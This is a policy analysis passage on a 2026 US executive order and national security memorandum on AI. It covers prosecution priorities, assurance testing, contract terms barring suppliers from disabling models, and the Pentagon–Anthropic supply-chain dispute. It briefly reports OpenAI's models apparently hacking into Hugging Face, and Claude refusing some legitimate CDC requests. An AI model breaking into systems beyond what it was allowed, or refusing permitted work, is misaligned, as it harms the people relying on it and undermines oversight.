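CISA's task also included helping small operators get defensive tools and frontier models, but Directive 26-04 does little for them. It binds only federal agencies, and none of the main actions in CISA's notice concerns access to tools. AFCEA reported that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and infrastructure operators to adopt the same practices, but a hospital with one computer technician might lack the staff to do so.

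Access to a powerful model might not help such a hospital much either, because the model could produce a long list of flaws in equipment that the hospital didn't build and can't alter. A short message with the flaw that matters and what to do about it this week would be more useful. Lorenc called that "a really important role for the government". If an operator can't patch a specialised industrial system, the advice can cover other precautions, such as disconnecting it from the internet.

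Gold Eagle could send such messages. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that shared information could "level the playing field" for local governments and other small operators that can't find flaws themselves. WaterISAC told the water utilities it serves about the launch two days later, in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), so at least one route to small operators already existed.

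It was less clear who could use the clearinghouse directly. The law firm McDonald Hopkins wrote in *Gold Eagle Initiative* that the clearinghouse was not yet open to the public and might stay limited to certain users. Banks may benefit first. K&L Gates noted in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that Treasury's remarks suggested an early focus on financial institutions, although the White House said the project covered critical infrastructure generally.

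### The instruction to prosecutors

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It names three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud (fraud carried out over electronic communications). It specifically includes people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully and then use that data to commit crimes.

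The section doesn't create new crimes or lengthen sentences, which only Congress could do. Hacking a hospital was just as illegal before the order, with or without AI. None of the three laws requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant used AI. The instruction affects which cases prosecutors choose when they can't pursue them all. It will do little about hackers in countries that won't extradite them.

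Security researchers who scan software with AI have limited reason to worry, because Section 4 applies to illegal access. A researcher who downloads an open-source program and searches it for flaws on her own machine hasn't accessed anyone else's computer. Testing a company's live website without permission is riskier, as it was before the order.

Section 4 is poorly suited to cases where no person meant to break in, as apparently happened when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. The federal hacking law generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and enforcing it more vigorously doesn't change that requirement.

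## What does the memorandum order the military and intelligence agencies to do?

The memorandum concerns AI that the government itself uses, while the order's security provisions concern AI that criminals and foreign states might use against American computers. The memorandum assumes that soldiers and intelligence analysts have had weaker models than the public can buy, and it blames earlier administrations for slowing adoption with bureaucracy and relying on single suppliers. It sets out a four-part policy, then gives agencies eleven tasks with deadlines and several without.

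### The four pillars

The policy has four parts, which the White House calls pillars. The first, adoption, requires agencies to find missions that AI could improve, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". The memorandum leaves agencies to decide which barriers are unnecessary. They might have to judge, for example, whether a six-month security review is unnecessary or is needed to keep a faulty system off a warship.

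Under the second pillar, adaptation, agencies should first use existing commercial or open-source AI from a range of large and small suppliers. If security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they can customise a model or build their own, and they should share the result with other agencies where possible. Including open-source AI matters because a supplier cannot switch off an open model that an agency runs itself.

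The assurance pillar requires agencies to test the systems they adopt and make sure those systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also contains the no-disable requirement for suppliers.

The last pillar, accountability, bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping to these limits. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) ranks the commitments among the clearest in any American AI policy document, but points out that the memorandum creates no oversight body or reporting duty to enforce them. Under a separate provision, an agency head who lets a company keep a contract despite repeated breaches of the policy must tell the White House in writing within 30 days.

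### What agencies have to be able to show about a system

The memorandum defines the four properties that assurance requires. The example in the table is a hypothetical system that searches drone footage for enemy vehicles.

| Property | Definition | What it would mean for the drone system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It finds the vehicles it should find in clear daylight footage |
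| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for | It still finds them in a dust storm, or under a new kind of camouflage |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives | Its operators can make it treat avoiding ambulances as more important than finding every truck |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed | Its operators notice a run of false alarms and fix or stop the system |

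A system can have some of these properties without the others. The drone system might work perfectly over the desert where its makers tested it but fail over snow, which would make it reliable but not robust.

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the standard "precise" in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations essays. He takes it to mean that agencies test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs and can cut it off "the moment it goes wrong".

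That is stricter than the wording. None of the definitions includes a measurable threshold, such as a maximum error rate. Correcting a system "as needed" could mean switching it off at once or retraining it next month. The memorandum also requires testing, but not necessarily before deployment. Nguyen himself adds that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it.

Steerability may be the hardest property for an agency to secure, because the developer of a commercial model shapes most of its behaviour during training. An agency can write instructions for the model and sometimes train it further, but it starts from behaviour that the developer chose. The definition doesn't say whose objectives it means, though Nguyen assumes they are the commander's.

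The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as how agencies prepare for, detect and recover from failures and attacks, but none of its public provisions uses the term. The drafters may have removed a task that used the term and kept the definition, or the term may appear in the classified annex.

### Deadlines and delivery

Nine of the eleven tasks with deadlines appear below. The other two are an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, due on 3 September 2026, and partnerships with companies to protect their models from theft, due on 3 October.

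| Task | Lead offices | Due | Public notice of the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue a classified annex | None named | 3 September | None known |
| Issue a policy on AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | 3 September | None known |
| Plan secure computing sites and an AI test range | President's science adviser; OMB | 3 September | Not required |
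| Update purchasing to bring in models from several vendors quickly | Secretary of War; Director of National Intelligence; other agencies with intelligence units | 3 October | Not required |
| Start joint exchanges of data and models | Director of National Intelligence; Secretaries of War and Energy; NSA director | 3 October | Not required |
| Start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management | 3 October | None known |
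| Develop and begin an AI training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War | 3 October | Not required |
| Write a joint strategy for AI risk | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of War; NSA director | 3 October | Publication after White House review |
| Submit standard testing methods | Secretary of War, through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Publication "where appropriate", after White House review |

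The administration does not appear to have announced the annex, the governance policy or the expert reserve, but that is weak evidence that any of them is late. The annex is classified, and the memorandum mentions publication for only two of the eleven tasks, so an agency could have met its deadline months ago without outsiders knowing.

Trump's 29 September order to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" also makes the documents harder to trace, because any that agencies finished after that date may use the new term.

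Some of the deadlines also require little. The personnel office only has to "initiate efforts to establish" its reserve, which it could do by appointing a working group. The curriculum is more demanding because the intelligence director and the Pentagon must develop and implement it by the same date.

### Getting new models onto secret networks

The purchasing task is meant to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff. Small Wars Journal reads the task as a tacit admission that classification and procurement rules had left the military behind. The Pentagon had already reached agreements with eight AI companies in May, so the harder problem may be repeating the process each time a better model comes out.

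Many secret networks have no connection to the public internet, so a model bought for one has to run on computers inside the network, and those computers need enough processing power. The memorandum therefore calls for a roadmap, led by science adviser Michael Kratsios and OMB, to give every part of the national security enterprise adequate computing. The roadmap should include new high-security sites for AI and a test range for national security uses.

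The memorandum doesn't describe the test range. Presumably it would resemble the ranges where the military tests weapons, so that testers could try the hypothetical drone system against decoys, jammed signals and hacking before it faced them in real use. Congress would have to fund the range.

The Energy Department's national laboratories are well suited to some of this work. They run several of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide for people considering government work. The memorandum also directs the department to develop national security uses of AI through its Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science.

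The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) suggests that the administration soon began to build on the roadmap. Trump signed this memorandum, on the security of classified and military networks, a week after NSPM-11. It orders a report on secret and top-secret cloud computing for civilian agencies, due on 10 September, and requires officials to coordinate the report with the computing roadmap.

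The exchanges of data and models are meant to stop agencies from doing the same work twice. If a Navy team adapts a model to translate intercepted radio traffic, an analyst at another agency should be able to find and use it. The exchanges have to work across several "enclaves", or separately protected networks, which is difficult because the barriers between them are designed to stop information from moving. Under NSPM-12, the NSA director, working through the Committee on National Security Systems, sets requirements for the technology that passes data between these networks. Pooling data and models would also let a spy or a careless employee leak more from one place.

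The memorandum also orders the Director of National Intelligence, with no deadline, to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including the chips and data centres behind it and how other countries use and govern it. The State Department then develops a strategy for sharing the findings with allies.

### Rules and tests

The most important missing document may be the governance policy. It will set the rules for using AI in national security systems, the government's term for computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information.

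The Committee on National Security Systems had to write the AI policy with OMB while the committee was changing. NSPM-12 re-established the committee under a chair from the National Security Council staff, with four members representing the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA, and gave it until 10 September to review all its existing policies. But the new structure should make the AI policy more effective if the committee issues it as a directive, because every agency that owns or operates a national security system must comply with the committee's directives.

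The memorandum directs the policy's drafters to follow OMB's April 2025 rules for AI in the rest of the government (M-25-21) as closely as is appropriate. Those rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, so a policy that followed them closely would restrain agencies more than the memorandum itself does.

Standard testing methods would let agencies rely more easily on each other's results when they test the same model. The Air Force, for example, could accept much of what the NSA had already found and concentrate on how the model behaves in its own aircraft. The methods must also cover how to confirm that a high-security system meets requirements and how to keep it working over time. That would be useful with frontier models, since a supplier's update can change how a system behaves.

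The joint risk strategy comes with guidance on baseline security practices. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, so the baseline would cover theft, tampering and outages. A model that gave a commander confident but wrong advice could still meet that baseline, and the agencies would have to catch the problem through the testing methods and the governance policy. The Congressional Research Service saw a similar emphasis in the order, as part of a shift from making AI behave well towards protecting it from attack.

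Agencies had to update their purchasing by 3 October, the same day the testing methods were due at the White House. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director then review the methods, with no deadline. Horizon says the cyber director's office has only a few dozen staff, and some of its AI specialists had recently left. The faster purchasing could therefore begin before the common tests exist, though new models wouldn't necessarily go untested in the meantime, because agencies already have their own ways of testing software.

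### Training and the expert reserve

The curriculum must teach staff to use AI systems according to the rules and must keep them informed about what the newest models can and can't do. Agencies must also use special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster.

The AI National Security Strategic Reserve is a more unusual idea. The Office of Personnel Management would assemble experts from outside government whom agencies could call on when needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the reserve as an admission that the government can't permanently hire the people it would need in a crisis. If a model that several agencies used started exposing secrets, for example, reservists might help find the cause and then return to their jobs.

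Small Wars Journal calls the concept "novel and untested" and expects problems with security clearances, intellectual property and pay. Clearance delays could defeat the purpose, since an expert who has to wait months is little use in an emergency. The office would need to clear people in advance and keep their clearances current.

The people best qualified for the reserve may also work for the companies whose models the government buys. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum doesn't explain how the reserve will work. The firm asks whether companies that want Pentagon or intelligence contracts might come to be informally expected to lend staff. An engineer from one supplier might also have to examine a rival's model, and the memorandum has no rule on conflicts of interest.

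### What changed from Biden's memorandum

The memorandum rescinds NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, and its "associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses NSM-25 of burdening agencies with "ideological mandates" and making them dangerously dependent on single vendors. The first charge may refer to passages such as one that asked government testers to consider discrimination and bias. The basis for the second is hard to find in NSM-25 itself. That document, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), made it government policy to increase competition among American AI developers, although that may have had little effect on what agencies bought.

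Much of NSM-25 has a counterpart in the new memorandum. Both call for national security agencies to use frontier AI, build computing sites for it, recruit specialists and protect American models from foreign spies. Both also have a classified annex and a promise to respect civil liberties.

Trump dropped several parts of NSM-25 that reached beyond the military and intelligence agencies. NSM-25 made bringing foreign AI experts to the United States a national security priority and told three departments to use every available legal power to attract them. The new memorandum doesn't mention immigration. NSM-25 also backed a program to give universities and nonprofits computing power for AI research, whereas the new roadmap covers only the national security enterprise.

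The new memorandum also mentions no international standards, including the political declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States announced in November 2023. NSM-25 had made a stable system of international AI governance one of its three objectives. The framework that accompanied it, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), required military uses of AI to follow the declaration. Rescinding the framework removed one instruction to follow the declaration but did not itself withdraw American support for it.

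### The list of prohibited uses

The 2024 framework contained most of Biden's detailed limits. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* lists three regulated categories: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affected federal employees. The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks to a minimum standard and monitor the systems afterwards, according to AGORA's summary, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024).

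The new memorandum doesn't name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, since the White House issued the two together. Some uses on the list are still illegal. For example, an agency that uses AI to punish people for lawful protest still violates the Constitution. But officials could see from the list, in advance, that particular projects were prohibited, including some that no statute clearly forbade. The accountability pillar's bans are broader and leave more to interpretation, and the public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

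The replacement rules were not due until 90 days after the old ones ended. Agencies had presumably written internal rules under the Biden framework, and the memorandum requires them to revise their policies once the new guidance is issued. Those internal rules may therefore have remained in use over the summer, and some may still be in use if the governance policy is unfinished.

### Who tests the models

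NSM-25 made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. The institute led unclassified pre-release tests for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks, while the Energy Department led on nuclear risks. Other agencies were to develop classified tests in their own fields. The new memorandum assigns testing to the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director, and doesn't mention Commerce.

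Nguyen accurately describes this as bringing testing "in-house", but the purpose of the testing also changes. The institute mainly tested whether a model would be dangerous once the public had it. The new methods test whether a system is good and secure enough for the government to use. A model could pass either test and fail the other. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about explosives might be safe for the public but useless to a bomb-disposal team.

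Civilian testing has also continued without NSM-25 because CAISI still has its agreements with developers. According to Horizon, the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations, though some of the work may be moving to the NSA, and OpenAI has publicly argued for keeping it in a civilian agency. Civilian cybersecurity standards still apply even to secret networks, because NSPM-12 requires national security systems to meet or exceed the standards of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. CAISI's position is weaker because it lost a presidential instruction that put it in the lead.

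### Continuity, dependence or speed

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, thinks the memorandum shows "more continuity than change" beneath the White House's rhetoric. He points to the human chain of command, an approach that NSM-25 also took and that experts from both parties have supported for years. His view also holds for speed. NSM-25 warned that the United States risked losing ground to competitors if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed", so Biden's officials also thought the agencies were moving too slowly.

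Small Wars Journal sees a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". It acknowledges that Trump kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties, but says he discarded several layers of review before deployment. The privacy group EPIC goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), arguing that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

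These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Horowitz mostly compares aims, which stayed much the same, while the critics compare checks. The public checks weakened on 5 June, when the list of prohibited uses and the required risk practices lost their presidential backing. How weak they remain depends on the governance policy, which could restore many of these checks or leave agencies to set their own.

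Nguyen thinks the memorandum is about managing dependence rather than choosing between speed and caution, since the government relies on AI that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". On this view, buying from several rivals, testing in-house and forbidding companies to disable their products all give the government more control over suppliers it can't replace. This explains some provisions that the argument about speed does not, because a government that wanted only to move fast could have signed a large contract with whichever company had the best model.

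His further claim, that the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, is less well supported. Small Wars Journal objects that the two have historically traded off, and that the memorandum assumes agencies can pursue them in parallel instead of requiring a system to pass one stage before entering the next. If a new model did badly in testing but a commander wanted it immediately, the commander might well get it, because the memorandum doesn't say that a failed test blocks deployment.

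Klare reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the critics and counts the memorandum's testing requirements as new restraints. He compares the memorandum with Trump's earlier directives, which mostly required officials to remove rules. By that comparison, ordering "rigorous" testing is a move towards caution, even though NSM-25 contained more of it.

Horowitz worries most about the people who will apply the memorandum. He argues that human accountability works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. Both he and Nguyen therefore want Congress to act. Nguyen wants legislators to put the accountability and testing provisions into the annual defence and intelligence bills, with money for independent evaluation. A statute would probably last longer than NSM-25, which was in force for 19 months before Trump rescinded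 it.

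## What does the memorandum demand of AI companies under contract?

The memorandum's most important provisions for AI companies that sell to the government are the no-disable requirement in section 2(c) and the instruction in section 3(b) for agencies to end contracts with companies that keep acting against the memorandum's policies. Both followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that was still in court in November 2026.

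### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the public version's, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those two bans as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

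That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

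Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company.

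The formal letters, dated 3 March, made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains much of why the rulings differ.

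The California case concerned section 3252, a procurement law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a risk.

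Lin relied heavily on what officials had done. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei the day after it became final to say they were "very close" to a deal. Officials also kept discussing Claude Mythos with the company. The government's reasons had changed too. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from future model updates.

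The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also asked the parties, as the law firm Jones Walker noted, whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, a question that became central to the ruling.

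On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this requires no bad motive, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever.

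In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson noted that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that "manipulate" refers to deceptive acts. A contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes is not acting deceptively.

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings on the statutes can both stand. The judges disagreed more directly about motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, whereas the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

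On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

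For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it. But Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An aircraft maker could use Claude for its payroll but not to design a fighter for the Air Force. Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider this, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

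### What the no-disable requirement covers

Trump signed the memorandum two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can act "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel need for their missions.

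The qualification about knowledge and approval is ambiguous. Most readers, including Nguyen, the former NSA official, apply it to everything in the list, which would let a company switch off a system if the government agrees. But the words come directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to modification. In that case, a company could never keep the ability to disable a system, even with permission. The first reading is more practical, since an agency might well want its supplier to shut down a system that hackers had taken over.

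The requirement also covers what a company could do, even if it doesn't intend to. A company that promises never to use a kill switch could still use it, although the reference to contractual clauses suggests that agencies may accept such a promise. A company's promise won't stop a foreign intelligence service, so agencies need "other means", such as security testing, to protect against adversaries.

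The memorandum does not demand "all lawful uses". That demand comes from Hegseth's January instruction and is separate from the no-disable requirement. Anthropic's two bans were only contract terms. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using Claude. According to evidence the government did not rebut in Lin's court, Anthropic also could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov would therefore have met most of the no-disable requirement before Trump issued it, even with both bans in place.

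### An update, a refusal, a suspension and a retirement

Suppose the Army uses Alder 4, the invented model, to plan supply convoys. The Army could connect to Alder's servers or run a copy on a classified network that Alder can't reach. The no-disable requirement has very different consequences in the two arrangements.

Alder finds a jailbreak and wants to add a safety filter. On its own servers it could do this within hours, but if the change is material it would first have to tell the Army and get approval. The memorandum doesn't define "materially". A filter aimed at one jailbreak may seem minor, but the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 also increased refusals of harmless requests, and a planner whose requests kept failing would notice. The jailbreak would keep working while Alder waited for approval. Alder could avoid the conflict by giving the government a separate version and updating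 only the public one.

On a classified network, the approval step may already exist. To update a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model rather than a patch, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it.

A refusal that Alder trained into the model is harder to classify. Suppose Alder 4 won't plan a route that it judges too dangerous for civilians. Alder hasn't modified the model, because it arrived that way. If Alder disclosed the refusal and the Army accepted the model, the government knew and approved. The Pentagon's stated worry in court was about undisclosed limits. According to Anthropic's reply brief, quoted by Law & Crime, the government had fallen back on the claim that the company might secretly build in limits that testing would miss.

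Even the developer may not know about every refusal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic caused these refusals deliberately. But the appeals court treated training itself as a form of manipulation under the 2018 law. An agency that read the no-disable requirement the same way could object to any trained refusal that interfered with its work. A sensible contract would list the known refusals and set out how the agency could get one changed.

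Account suspension is the clearest case. If Alder's automated systems flag the Army's requests as a breach of its usage policy and lock the account, the convoy planners lose their tool without warning. Alder would have to exempt the Army from automatic suspension or get an official's approval before locking the account. The copy on the classified network has no account to lock. Alder could sue over a breach of its terms or decline to sell the next version, but that copy would keep running.

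Developers also retire old models, often to free computing power for new ones. If Alder withdrew Alder 4 from its servers, the Army would lose a system it had tested and have to test the replacement, even if the replacement was better. The contract could require Alder to keep the old version available for several years or to hand over a copy.

A copy on the Army's own network would keep working after the company retired the model, but it would gradually fall behind newer versions. The no-disable requirement doesn't oblige a company to supply those versions, so it doesn't remove the dependence that concerned the appeals court. The memorandum's instruction to buy from several vendors reduces that dependence more, because the Army could turn to another company.

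### When must an agency end a contract?

Section 3(b) applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other relevant agencies must direct termination "to the maximum extent permissible by law".

The wording suggests that one incident isn't enough, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many are, whether conduct before 5 June counts, or whether a company gets a warning and a chance to respond. It's unclear whether Anthropic's refusal to drop its two bans would qualify. Anthropic could call it one disagreement in one negotiation, while the Pentagon could count each rejected draft and add the occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation.

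The standard is also odd because section 2 consists mostly of instructions to agencies, such as to adopt AI quickly. A company can't carry out those instructions for an agency, but it can obstruct an agency that is trying to. Crowell & Moring interprets section 3(b) as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The drafters probably meant this, but the text is vaguer and broader. For example, section 2 also forbids embedding ideological bias in AI, so officials could invoke section 3(b) against a company whose models they considered biased.

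Section 3(b) sets no deadline for the terminations, though some summaries give one. The confusion may come from the paragraphs on either side, which both set 90-day deadlines.

### Default and convenience

The memorandum allows termination "for default or for convenience", and the choice between them can be worth millions of dollars to a supplier. The table shows how federal contracting rules usually treat each, though individual agreements can differ.

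| | Termination for convenience | Termination for default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agency needs | A decision that ending the contract is in the government's interest | A failure by the supplier to do what the contract requires |
| What the supplier receives | Payment for work done and reasonable costs of winding down, but not the profit it expected on the rest | Payment for work the agency has accepted |
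| What the supplier may owe | Usually nothing | The extra cost of buying the remaining work elsewhere |
| Effect on later bids | Usually small | A damaging mark on its record |

Suppose the Army ends Alder's $100 million contract after accepting $40 million of work. After a termination for convenience, Alder keeps the $40 million and might recover another $3 million for winding down. After a termination for default, it keeps the $40 million, but if a competitor charges $80 million for the remaining $60 million of work, Alder may owe the $20 million difference.

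A default requires a breach of the contract itself, not just of the president's policy. If Alder's contract lacks a no-disable term, the Army can't treat the ability to suspend an account as a default and would have to end the contract for convenience. Including that term in new contracts turns a disagreement about policy into a possible breach. If a court later finds that the supplier did not default, the termination normally counts as one for convenience, which gives the supplier better terms.

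### Subcontractors and waivers

Section 3(b) also covers contracts under which a company serves an agency as a subcontractor. This matters for AI developers because the military often gets their models through another company's product. In the episode Michael complained about, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports in the court record.

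An agency usually has no direct contract with a subcontractor, so to remove an AI company in that position it would have to persuade the main contractor to drop the company, or end the main contract. The main contractor could therefore lose its contract because of its supplier's behaviour, which gives it a reason to avoid suppliers that might quarrel with the government. Still, section 3(b) is much narrower than Hegseth's February order, because it covers only work for the agencies, not everything a contractor buys.

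Agency heads may also create a waiver process for companies they can't do without. Each waiver must have a fixed term of at most one year, and the section doesn't specify whether an agency can renew it. Acceptable reasons include urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. The agency must take steps to reduce the risk, and its head must personally report each waiver to the president's science adviser and national security adviser.

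The NSA might need such a process. According to news reports cited by Lin, it had begun deploying Mythos by about mid-April, weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. If the Pentagon decided that Anthropic had engaged in the forbidden pattern of conduct, a waiver could let the NSA keep using the model.

### Has any contract ended, and what do new ones require?

No termination under section 3(b) has become public. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the March designation, but the government told Lin's court that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Lin said her injunction was the reason. Either way, the decision to remove Claude came three months before the memorandum and relied on other laws.

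Lin's order still allows agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully, and section 3(b) gives them a reason to consider it. Klare wrote in September that many federal agencies were still using Claude in some form, but some of those agencies do no national security work, so section 3(b) wouldn't apply to them.

No standard contract clause issued under the memorandum appears to be public, and agencies didn't have to publish their updated purchasing rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's four pillars to become contract requirements. For now, the best public evidence of the Pentagon's terms is Hegseth's January instruction on "any lawful use", which predates the memorandum.

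Other suppliers have reportedly negotiated over safeguards. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and the two sides had allegedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, published by The Information and recounted in Lin's order. If the layer works, it suggests a company can accept the Pentagon's legal terms and still build in some protection.

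### The argument for tools that nobody can withdraw

Soldiers who rely on a system have to know it will work when they need it. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer under missile attack can't wait for the company to approve an exception.

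Katsas took the danger seriously and wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". At the May hearing, he and Judge Neomi Rao had also stressed that AI models are unpredictable, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business.

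This argument supports the no-disable requirement well, because few people would want a private company to be able to shut down a missile-defence system during an attack. It is a weaker argument for singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its worry about hidden training applies equally to OpenAI, Google and every other supplier. The remaining reason to single out Anthropic is distrust, and the Pentagon's evidence for it was mixed. The executive's question about the military operation had alarmed Michael, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nothing in Lin's record shows the company trying to stop it.

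### The argument that companies need room to refuse

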